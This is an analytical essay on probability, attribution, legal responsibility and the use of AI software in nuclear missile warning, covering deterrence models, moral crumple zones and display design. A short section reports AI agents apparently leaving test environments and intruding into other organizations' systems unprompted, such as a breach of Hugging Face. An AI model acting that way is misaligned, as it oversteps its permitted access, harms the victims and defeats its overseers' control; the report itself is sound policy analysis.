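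Later scholars have not found a fixed rule either. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) describes the court's approach as highly flexible but consistent with general principles of procedure. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* argues that an implicit standard was developing in the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases, but that a 2005 judgment on Uganda's conduct in the Congo made it unclear again.

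Many international lawyers think a state should have "clear and convincing" evidence of an armed attack before it uses force. The phrase comes from national courts, where it describes a standard between the ordinary civil one and the criminal one. In a survey published in 1982, US federal judges on average put "clear and convincing" at about 75 percent and "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90 percent, though individual judges differed widely. Like the threshold for action, each figure implies a view about how much worse one error is than the other.

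| Standard | Approximate probability | Harm of wrongly finding guilt, compared with wrongly clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Above 50% | Equal |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 3 times as bad |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 9 times as bad |
| Launching missiles, in the running example | 99% | 100 times as bad |

One satellite alarm on the crisis day, which implied a 78 percent chance of attack, would just meet the "clear and convincing" standard on these figures but fall far short of the threshold for a launch. A government that promised to retaliate only on "clear and convincing" evidence might therefore be setting too low a standard.

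Courts have good reason to avoid such translations, because a probability may come mostly from the prior. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that any one spectator sneaked in is 50.1 percent, but few people would want a court to make him pay on that evidence alone. An analyst may reasonably start from a country's record of past attacks, but a court wants evidence about the attack in question. In the Oil Platforms case, the judges gave little weight to a threat that Iran's president had made three months before the missile struck.

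A case can also be hard to judge because it usually has several parts. To blame a government for a terrorist's nuclear bomb, one might have to show that the material came from that country, that officials released it on purpose, and that they knew what the recipients planned. If each step is 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the chance that all three are true is 51 percent. A court that checked each part separately could find the whole case proved even though it was barely more likely than not.

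A number also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, so US intelligence agencies try to state confidence separately from likelihood. Judges may also not want to announce how often they are willing to be wrong. In a dissent in the Corfu Channel case, the Soviet judge Sergei Krylov objected that one cannot condemn a state on the basis of probabilities. Strictly speaking, every judgement about a disputed fact is based on probabilities, but he had a point about legitimacy, because people are more likely to accept a verdict if they can see evidence specific to the case and hear the accused answer it.

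Leaders cannot leave out the probability in the same way, because they have to compare the risk of acting with the risk of waiting. They also need evidence they can show others later. The United States might have had a stronger case in 2003 if it had recovered missile fragments and taken the officer's statement in 1987.

### Holding suppliers of nuclear material accountable

Some governments try to deter nuclear terrorism by threatening whoever supplies the material. Dunlop and Smith suggest that the United States and Russia jointly announce that they would hold the supplier responsible, since forensics might reveal where the material came from. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold the country "fully accountable" for the consequences of transferring any nuclear weapons or material.

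The threat makes sense against a government that is considering selling a bomb, because that government can decide not to sell. It makes less sense against a government that is robbed, which did not choose the attack and may not know that anything is missing. Critics object that treating both as "suppliers" punishes negligence as if it were an attack. In the case Dunlop and Smith describe, terrorists obtain material in Russia and explode a bomb in Moscow, so Russia is both the careless supplier and the victim.

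Even a good forensic match doesn't establish who is responsible. Suppose laboratories are 95 percent sure that the material came from a certain country, and that other evidence makes a deliberate transfer 20 percent likely if it did. The probability that the country's government deliberately supplied the material is then only 19 percent. A leader who heard "95 percent match" on television might mistake that figure for the probability that the government was responsible.

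Defenders of a broad threat can reply that negligence deserves a penalty too, since governments control their own guards and locks. A state that expects to be punished for a theft has a reason to prevent one. But if officials expect the penalty to be retaliation as soon as investigators trace a bomb to their state, they may conceal a theft during the days when a warning could help find the weapon.

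A better policy would be to reserve force for deliberate suppliers and to demand compensation, inspections and better security from negligent ones. A government that promptly reported a theft and helped with the search should face a much milder response than one that hid it. Some cases would still be hard, such as an official who sold material without his government's approval. If he used his position to do it, the sale might legally count as an act of the state, but retaliation would mostly punish people who had no part in it.

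### Deterrence when nobody is sure who attacked

Threats are harder to design when there are several suspects. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, analyze this with a mathematical model intended mainly for cyberattacks. There are several possible attackers and one defender, and events happen in the following order:

1. By chance, one of the possible attackers may get an opportunity to attack. Only he knows how much he would gain, and he decides whether to do it.
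2. The defender receives a signal. It may point to the right attacker or the wrong one, it may miss the attack, or it may be a false alarm.
3. The defender uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each suspect is to be guilty, and retaliates against any suspect for whom that probability is high enough.

Retaliating against a guilty attacker gains the defender y, and retaliating against an innocent one costs her 1 − y. She therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, she needs to be more than 75 percent sure. If retaliation costs an attacker one unit, he attacks when his gain is greater than

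Σ [P(s | he attacks) − P(s | nobody attacks)] × P(retaliation against him | s)

where the sum covers every signal s. This is the amount by which attacking raises his chance of suffering retaliation. An attacker who would often be blamed anyway has less to lose by attacking.

Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would want to retaliate if she knew who was guilty, which sets aside the doubts about whether retaliation does any good. They also assume that the attackers know how good her detection is and that, at least in the basic model, she cannot commit in advance to a particular response.

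When there are several suspects, more attacks by one can encourage the others to attack. Suppose two suspects attack equally often and a signal cannot distinguish them, so each is 50 percent likely to be guilty. If the first starts attacking three times as often as the second, the second is only 25 percent likely to be guilty of the next attack. The second is then less likely to face retaliation, so it attacks more too. Wolitzky told MIT News that always blaming Russia and China first would give North Korea and Iran impunity.

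Attackers sometimes exploit this. US authorities say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers are most likely to imitate a rival who is known to be aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute.

Better detection can make things worse if the additional cases it detects are hard to attribute. In one example with invented figures, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. After its sensors improve, it detects them all, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks.

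| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks detected | 67% | 100% |
| Israeli attacks that look Saudi | 0% | 33% |
| Israel attacks when it has the chance | 80% | 100% |
| Saudi Arabia attacks when it has the chance | 50% | 100% |

Before the change, a signal pointing to Saudi Arabia was always right. If nobody changed their behavior, it would now be right only 38 percent of the time, below the 75 percent that Iran requires. Iran therefore stops retaliating after such signals, and Saudi Arabia can attack freely. The extra Saudi attacks make signals pointing to Israel less reliable too, so Iran stops retaliating altogether. The overall chance of an attack rises from 43 to 67 percent, although Iran now misses fewer attacks.

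A search for certainty can also backfire. Suppose the United States retaliates fairly often when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and then learns that only North Korean hackers use a certain piece of code. If it finds that code in an attack, it can be certain who is responsible. But if it doesn't, it has a new reason to doubt that North Korea is guilty, so it retaliates less often. In the paper's example, this raises the chance of a North Korean attack from 25 to 33 percent. Something similar could happen after a nuclear explosion if leaders expected perfect forensic proof and became unwilling to act on strong but incomplete evidence.

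Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model, because the defender can take each remaining alarm more seriously. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender can attribute the newly detected ones correctly, or if detecting an attack is independent of identifying who did it. But missing an attack can be better than detecting one the defender cannot attribute, because an undetected attack does not confuse the evidence about other suspects.

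An accidental nuclear explosion that looks like an attack would be a false alarm in these terms. Learning to recognize accidents quickly should therefore improve deterrence as well as prevent mistaken retaliation. This extends the model beyond its original subject. Nuclear attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, so rivals have few chances to learn how a defender responds, and the defender has little data for judging rivals. But the basic effect requires only that suspecting one state more means suspecting another less, which would also happen after a nuclear explosion.

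Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit herself in advance should promise firmer retaliation after some signals but sometimes milder retaliation after ambiguous ones. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky advise the United States to accept that it cannot answer every cyberattack. In a later model, from *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022), the defender can send signals about her ability to retaliate, and she can sometimes gain by leaving them vague.

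### Honest and reasonable mistakes

People who act on a wrong attribution often believe they are responding to an attack. A mistaken belief is honest if the person really held it, and reasonable if a careful person with the same information could have held it too.

In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg judged such a mistake by what the commander knew at the time. The German general Lothar Rendulic had ordered his retreating troops to destroy towns and villages in northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a large Soviet force to pursue him, but it never came. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this charge. It found that the destruction could have seemed necessary to him then, even though it turned out to be unnecessary.

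Under the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, a mistake of fact excuses someone only if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. An officer who honestly took a school for a barracks might be innocent of deliberately attacking civilians, even if he had been careless. Military discipline and many national laws on self-defense also require the belief to have been reasonable. A mistake that came from relying on an old target entry, as in the Minab case, can fail that test even if it was honest.

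A state may not have the same defense. In the Oil Platforms case, the judges asked whether Iran had in fact attacked the United States, not whether US officers had good reason to think so. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake should help a state at all. If it does not, a president who launched on a convincing false alarm might escape conviction for some crimes, while his country would still be responsible for an unlawful attack. That would be sensible, since the victims would have a claim even if nobody had behaved badly.

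### Commanders and the responsibility gap

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally responsible if he knew, or should have known, that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to a machine's error. A program cannot commit a crime, and a subordinate who honestly believed the program's output may not have committed one either, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

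The philosophers Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007) described a more general problem, which Matthias called the "responsibility gap". Programmers may be unable to predict what a machine will do if it learns from experience, and a commander cannot control each action of a machine that acts on its own. Blaming the programmers or the commander seems unfair, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons, because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

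One reply is that the commander chose to use the machine and should answer for that choice. He can know that it will make errors without knowing which ones. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a +972 Magazine report that Israeli soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. A commander who knew that figure and let his staff approve Lavender's output without checking it would be accepting that rate of error.

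Another reply compares weapons with bridges. Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never fall, so society decides how safe it must be. If the builders met that standard and the bridge still fell in an extraordinary storm, perhaps nobody is to blame. On this view, a death does not always require a guilty person. What matters is whether someone set a proper standard for the machine and tested it honestly. For nuclear warning, nobody can test the standard directly, because there have been too few real attacks to test it against.

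A senior official could also accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. There would then be somebody to punish, but it might be unfair to punish her for something she could neither foresee nor prevent. The arrangement would work better if she could also delay or reject the system, because otherwise it would shield everyone else from blame without making the system any safer.

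The nuclear officer's case is less extreme than Sparrow's, since the machine only advises and people make the decision. But responsibility is still hard to assign because many people contribute a little. Developers choose the training data, buyers accept the system, an officer repeats its number and a president acts on the officer's words. Each may have done an acceptable job, in which case no one is clearly responsible for the outcome.

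### Moral crumple zones

When responsibility is spread so widely, people may blame whoever was closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies accidents with automated systems and how the media reported them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This may be deliberate or unintended.

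*Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column by John Naughton, lists operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots and the safety driver of an Uber test car as people who had limited control over an automated system but bore a great deal of responsibility when it failed.

The nearest person is sometimes at fault. The Uber driver had been looking at her phone before the car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had earlier decided not to charge the company. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but people predictably fail at supervising a machine that nearly always works, so blaming her does not settle whether Uber should have designed the job differently.

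Excusing operators in every case would not help either, because an officer who knew he would never be blamed for repeating a machine's number might stop checking it. Blame should depend on what the person could realistically have done. An officer with the raw data, ten minutes and the authority to question the warning deserves more blame than the sergeant in the 2028 story.

The analyst whose AI-assisted report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship is a harder case. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their information came from, and that AI makes such false confidence easier. The analyst probably had time to read the ship's manifest, so he bears some of the blame. His superiors share it, because there were reportedly no common rules for catching such errors.

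### Following and overriding a 95 percent warning

Suppose an officer sees the satellite alarm and then the program's "95 percent". In the quiet year of the running example, the program's built-in prior is far too high, and the chance of attack is only 1.9 percent. On the crisis day it is 98.6 percent. Of 1,000 such warnings, about 19 would be real and 981 false under the quiet year's conditions, compared with 986 real and 14 false under those of the crisis day.

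| | Real attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 19 | 981 |
| Crisis day | 986 | 14 |

An officer who passes on "95 percent" in the quiet year overstates the danger by a factor of fifty. Whether he is to blame depends on what he knew. If his training covered built-in priors and the screen showed this one, he made an avoidable mistake. If nobody had told him about the prior, his belief was reasonable, and the people who designed and approved the display bear more of the blame. Punishing only the officer would then make him a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system he had little control over.

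An officer who overrides the warning in the quiet year would be right in 981 cases and wrong in 19. His reasoning would be just as good in those 19 cases as in the others, and he should not be blamed for them. But to override the warning well, he would report a small chance of attack, which could still justify precautions. If he reported "no attack" because he disliked the machine or feared starting a war, he would deserve criticism even in the 981 cases where he was right. On the crisis day, the same override would be wrong in 986 cases, and he would need strong new evidence to justify it.

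People find it hard to judge decisions in this way. In a 1988 study, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon's decision to operate and gave readers the same information about the risks that the surgeon had. Readers rated the decision better when the patient lived than when the patient died. An inquiry after a nuclear war would be under much greater pressure to treat a bad outcome as proof of a bad decision.

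Some philosophers argue that outcomes should affect blame somewhat. A drunk driver who kills a child seems guiltier than one who gets home safely. The outcome matters for compensation, because only victims need it, but it is a poor guide to whether an officer should keep his post, since a careless officer who was lucky is likely to be careless again.

Unequal blame could also change what officers do. An officer who wrongly overrides the machine can't cite its output in his defense, as he could if he had wrongly followed it. Suppose an officer expects ten times as much blame for wrongly dismissing an attack as for wrongly reporting one. If he cared only about blame, he would report an attack whenever its probability was above 1/11, or about 9 percent, regardless of what would be best for the country. An institution that ridiculed anyone who raised a false alarm could create the opposite incentive.

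By Stanislav Petrov's own account, his superiors praised him at first after the 1983 alarm, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the duty log. He had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Recognizing his decision publicly would have drawn attention to the faulty satellite system and the people responsible for it.

### AI agents outside their test environments in 2026

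In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, had left test environments and intruded into other organizations' systems, apparently without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). To the victims, such an intrusion could look like the work of criminals or a hostile state. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of how the EU will enforce its AI rules. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, while Bloomberg reported that it was preparing formal investigations, which could lead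 to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The EU's AI Act exempts research, so the companies may argue that it does not cover accidents during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. That would make the companies responsible for how they prepared the tests, even if no employee had intended or foreseen the intrusions.

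## Preparing the display, the rules and the people

The sergeant in the 2028 story cannot redesign his screen or work out what "95 percent" means in the two minutes he has. Other people have to do both before an alarm. The United States has a reason to start now because its armed forces are buying new AI software for missile warning.

### Plans for AI in missile warning

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force reduce false missile tracks. The software judges how likely a tracked object is to be a missile from how fast and how high it is flying and what shape it has.

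The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has a newer and broader project. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on September 24, 2026. DIU wants software that combines video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports into one picture of missile and space threats. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It must also attribute events to particular actors and issue alerts with confidence scores. These alerts may go to an analyst, to someone who supervises the system, or straight into an automated process.

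DIU requires "transparent reasoning" and a record of where the data came from, which would help an officer check an alert. But the call does not define the confidence score, so a raw score, a posterior probability or a language model's rating of its own answer might qualify. DIU also asks for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded. A calibrated program would often be less confident in those conditions, and a bidder could appear to meet the requirement by overstating its program's confidence.

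US Strategic Command already uses AI in some form. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Six months earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, reported seeing no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The two statements are compatible, because software can analyze data for nuclear commanders without being part of the formal command system.

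### What the screen should show

The display should show the prior and the strength of the evidence as separate figures. An officer who sees only "95 percent" cannot tell whether the chance of attack is 1.9 percent, as in the quiet year, or 98.6 percent, as on the crisis day.

The drawback is that somebody has to combine the two figures, and most people do this badly. In 2017 the psychologists Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs reviewed 35 papers on such problems. About 4 percent of people found the right answer when the problem used probabilities, and about 24 percent when it used counts such as "2 in 100". The screen should therefore use counts, but it should also do the multiplication and show the result for more than one prior. Before any alarm sounds, a small group of intelligence officers could choose that day's prior. Politicians might press them to keep it low, so they should record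 their reasons for choosing it.

A list of rival explanations reminds an officer what to check. In the puzzle experiments, students who saw the AI's probability for every option seemed better at correcting its errors than those who read a fluent explanation. However, officers may assume any list is complete, so the list needs a line for "something else".

Raw data should remain available because officers identified the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking the sensors. Reading such data takes time, and the skill fades without practice, so keeping the data available also means paying for regular training.

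Software can flag an unfamiliar input by measuring how different it is from everything in the training data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge for using AI safely in nuclear decisions. If developers set the flag to appear for 1 percent of ordinary launches, officers who see six to 20 missiles in a shift would see it about once every five to 17 shifts, often enough to remember what it means. A new type of enemy missile would also set it off. Officers therefore have to learn that the flag means the program's probability is unreliable, not that the warning is false.

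The display should also flag old information. Keating reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir changed its Maven system so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Showing a date beside each item of evidence would be a simpler safeguard, but it would help only if somebody looks at the date.

### A warning message rewritten

Suppose that at 02:14 on a night in the quiet year, the satellite alarm sounds and the program analyzes the signal. A poor message would be:

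> Missile attack on North America. Confidence 95 percent.

This presents an infrared signal as an attack and leaves out the prior, the source and every other explanation. A better message would be:

| Item | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Event | Possible missile launch. One infrared satellite, 02:14. |
| Chance of attack | 2 in 100 on an ordinary day, 99 in 100 on a crisis day. Today's rating: ordinary. |
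| Strength of evidence | About 6,900 times as probable with an attack as without one, if the equipment is working. |
| Other explanations | Sunlight on clouds, equipment fault, test data, space launch, something else. No launch notice matches. |
| Next evidence | Radar should detect any missiles by 02:28. |
| Familiarity | The signal resembles the training data. |
| Source | Software estimate. No officer has reviewed the raw data yet. |

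The figure of 6,900 is the product of two likelihood ratios, 361 for the alarm and 19 for the program. If the radars are working and have detected nothing by 02:28, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100.

The better message takes around half a minute to read, which is a quarter of the sergeant's time. The first two lines could stay on the main screen with the rest beside them, and an officer who sees the same layout every day will read it faster. The line about the rating is still a weak point, because if a crisis begins overnight and nobody updates the rating, the screen will imply a 2 percent chance of attack when the true figure is much higher.

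The uncertainty also has to reach the president unchanged. The crew of the Vincennes dropped the word "possible" from "possible F-14" within about a minute. If each of four people has an 80 percent chance of repeating a qualification, it reaches the fifth person only 41 percent of the time. The lines for the event and its source should therefore be sent as text that nobody along the way can edit. Officers can add their own signed judgements underneath.

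Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever staff use generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. Commanders had no such notice before they sent aircraft toward the Chinese cargo ship. But once staff use AI in nearly every report, readers will learn very little from a general label. Stating what the AI did would be more useful, for example that it translated a manifest or concluded what the cargo was.

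### Rules for the first minutes

An officer should record his own estimate before he sees the machine's. In the alien experiment, doing this made people copy poor advice less often under a timer. It also added about 14 seconds per puzzle, a delay a warning officer could probably accept. Two officers should write down their estimates separately, so that a commander can see whether they agreed before the machine influenced them. This helps little if the officers have no raw data to judge, and it may make a stubborn officer cling to a wrong first answer.

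A second rule is to assign someone to argue that the warning is an error. After dismissing signs of the Egyptian and Syrian attack in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to challenge its own assessments. However, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that a person playing devil's advocate stimulates less original thinking in a group than one who really disagrees.

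Arguing for error can also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, recalls two US Army privates whose radar detected a very large group of aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor in 1941. One of them tested the equipment and found no fault, but headquarters told them the planes were friendly bombers. Nuño and Standley warn that an enemy could plant such an explanation, for instance by persuading officers that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. Whoever argues for error should therefore have to name a check that could prove them wrong. If enough people are on the call, someone else should argue that the attack is real.

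Leaders should fix their thresholds in advance because people's preferences change with the options they are shown. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. They imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Among participants told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent supported it. In a separate group told it would kill two million, 27.6 percent did.

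The researchers then showed people both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for a strike rose to 40 percent, because the smaller one now looked moderate. A president with a list of attack options and seven minutes to choose could make the same comparison. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* adds that emotional responses can lower the threshold for escalation and calls for better decision processes.

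A threshold set in calm conditions cannot bind a US president, who alone decides, but it can serve as a reference, so that anyone who wants to depart from it has to explain what has changed. Governments should keep the threshold secret, because a rival who knew it could design an attack to stay below it.

Requiring confirmation from a physically different source before any launch protects against many shared errors, but it takes time and misses some attacks. If two independent sensors each detect 90 percent of attacks, at least one will detect 99 percent of them, but both will detect only 81 percent. Nuño and Standley say that US insiders call these missed detections "the silent sensor syndrome". The rule should apply to launching missiles but not to moving leaders or dispersing aircraft, where missing an attack is a worse mistake than responding to a false alarm.

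### Hotlines and launch notices

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or about unidentified objects on their warning systems, if either could lead to war between them. Since 1988 they have also promised at least a day's notice of long-range ballistic missile launches.

These arrangements are cheap, but they often fail at the last step. Norway's launch notice in 1995 probably never reached the Russian radar crew. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in 2022, but it did not prevent the two-day wait for a public explanation. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint center in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data, but it never opened.

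If launch notices went directly into the warning software, the screen could show whether a notice matches the detected track. An attacker could announce a test as cover, so a notice should count only for the number, place and direction of the missiles it describes, and a notice of one rocket should not be used to explain forty.

Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposed a US–Chinese hotline for AI and talks on how to handle AI errors. The summit brought no concrete announcements on AI, according to AsiaNews (2026).

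### Drills and scored forecasts

Officers cannot learn from fully realistic drills alone. If one alarm in 1,000 is real and a crew drills once a week at that rate, it will face its first simulated attack after about 19 years on average. But if drills include many attacks, officers may come to expect them.

Experiments with rare targets suggest how to combine the two. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images like airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. In later work, short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Warning crews could likewise train on long stretches of false alarms, broken up by short sessions in which attacks are common. The instructor should state the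 prior at the start of each session, so nobody mistakes the drill's rate of attacks for the real one.

Airports test their screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. A warning center should run such tests on separate simulators rather than its working screens, because a test on a live computer caused the alarm of November 1979.

Nuño and Standley criticize US nuclear exercises for following a script that planners write months ahead. In the script, the attack comes only after tension rises, extra staff arrive and command aircraft take off. They want no-notice drills in which a team playing the enemy also uses cyberattacks and deception. Such drills could alarm a rival, as a NATO exercise did in 1983. The organizers could reduce that danger by telling the rival about the exercise in advance without telling their own crews when it will happen.

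Drills should also end with a score for each person's probabilities. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) finds that leaders' biases include overconfidence and the "illusion of validity", which means being surer of a judgement than the evidence allows. A leader or officer who never states a number can always misremember a judgement as more accurate than it was. Scoring works best alongside instruction. Welton Chang and his colleagues reported in 2016 that about an hour of training in probability improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in a four-year US forecasting tournament.

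However, the Brier score is a poor choice for very rare events. Suppose one officer puts the chance of an attack at 0.1 percent, another puts it at 2 percent, and the attack happens. Their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.960, almost the same, although the first officer thought the attack 20 times less likely. A logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) for an event that happens, gives 6.9 and 3.9, so it penalizes false certainty much more. It is infinite for anyone who said zero, which is useful for teaching in a drill but makes the score hard to use in promotion decisions.

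### Whether AI will reduce error

Agahi suggests that AI software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier missiles to help expose false alarms. It could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings that indicate a broken instrument. A program might have recognized the changing totals of June 1980 as a fault within seconds.

If software removed nine in ten of the false alarms in the running example and lost no real attacks, the chance that an alarm meant an attack would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent in the quiet year and from 78 to 97 percent on the crisis day. If the software also discarded one in ten real attacks as false tracks, the crisis figure would still be about 97 percent, but the share of missed attacks would rise from 1 to about 11 percent. Officers looking only at alarms would not notice this, so a buyer should ask both what share of false alarms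 the software fails to remove and what share of real attacks it discards.

Slovic and Lin think today's AI could help start a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information and speeding up escalation, even if it never recommends a strike. A president with seven minutes can spend 21 seconds on each of 20 reports, but only seven seconds on each of 60.

They also argue that accurate information is not enough. In one example, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and an official who is already worried sees preparations for an attack, though the launchers might equally be moving to avoid an attack. The Iran survey supports their point that people can misjudge accurate figures, but it tested members of the public without any AI, so it does not show that AI makes the problem worse. *Devil on the Shoulder (2026)*, a conference paper, goes further and suggests that AI decision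 support may push nuclear leaders toward aggression by speeding up decisions to use force.

Shanahan worries about false confidence. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many others feed information into them. A small error in one AI model could pass through several of these systems and reach a leader who does not know that AI was involved. If several systems use the same model, their agreement is no more reassuring than agreement among sensors that share a fault.

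The optimists and the pessimists are mostly talking about different tasks. Agahi also doubts that AI can tell whether a launch is a genuine threat, because this depends on political and military context. The case for AI is strong in distinguishing a missile from sunlight, where it can be tested against thousands of past examples, but nobody has such examples for an enemy's intentions. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also sees potential benefits from AI in work such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. It would be sensible to buy software that filters tracks and finds faults, and that either shows its inferences about intent on a separate display or makes none.

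### Promises of human control

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI, according to The Edge Singapore. He called the principle a good place to start.

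The statement covers the decision to use weapons but not the warning that leads to it, so a president who launched because of a false "95 percent" would still have complied. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. That paper did not mention AI, but the word "informing" would cover a warning center. The US commitment of May 2026 uses similar wording.

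The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 and demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, the United Nations reported. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) records a vote of 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. Every state with nuclear weapons opposed the resolution or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The resolution therefore shows what other countries want but does not bind the nuclear-armed states, which would have to make the changes.

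Outsiders also have no simple way to verify such promises, as War on the Rocks notes. An inspector can count missile silos, but two control rooms that look identical may run different software, and an update can change that software overnight. The pledges still have some value because they give officials who oppose automatic launch something to cite, and they require almost nothing of those who make them.

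Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, thinks that asking about human control is not enough if leaders depend on AI assessments to keep up. In the nonprofit's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), she calls on every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular examination of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized nuclear use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately, but Williams thinks AI may invalidate both assumptions. She adds that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear officials do not understand AI.

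A review could reveal faults that a pledge would not, such as a confidence score with no stated prior or two "independent" systems that share a model. A country could also change its own equipment in response, without a rival's agreement. However, outsiders would need access to some of the government's most secret systems, and their findings would go out of date with each major software update. Reviewers could address the second problem by requiring, before every update, a fixed set of tests that includes the rare cases that caused past alarms.

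### A human who sees only the summary

Suppose the rules require an officer to approve every warning, but he sees only "attack, 95 percent" and knows nothing else. He might approve all such warnings, or reject one in five because he feels uneasy. As he can't tell real warnings from false ones, he would reject one in five of each. Either way, his approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and add no evidence, though a president might mistake it for a second opinion.

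If he had the raw data and approved 95 percent of real warnings but only 10 percent of false ones, his approval would have a likelihood ratio of 9.5. In the quiet year, his approval would raise the chance of attack from 1.9 to about 15 percent, and his rejection would lower it to 0.1 percent. On the crisis day, his rejection would still leave a 79 percent chance of attack, so his judgement alone could not rule out an attack.

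Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* attributes Petrov's correct judgment in 1983 more to instinct than to any formal protocol. But Petrov also knew the system's faults and had a crew who could check its data. A modern officer with Petrov's character but neither of these advantages might have no grounds for doubting the display.

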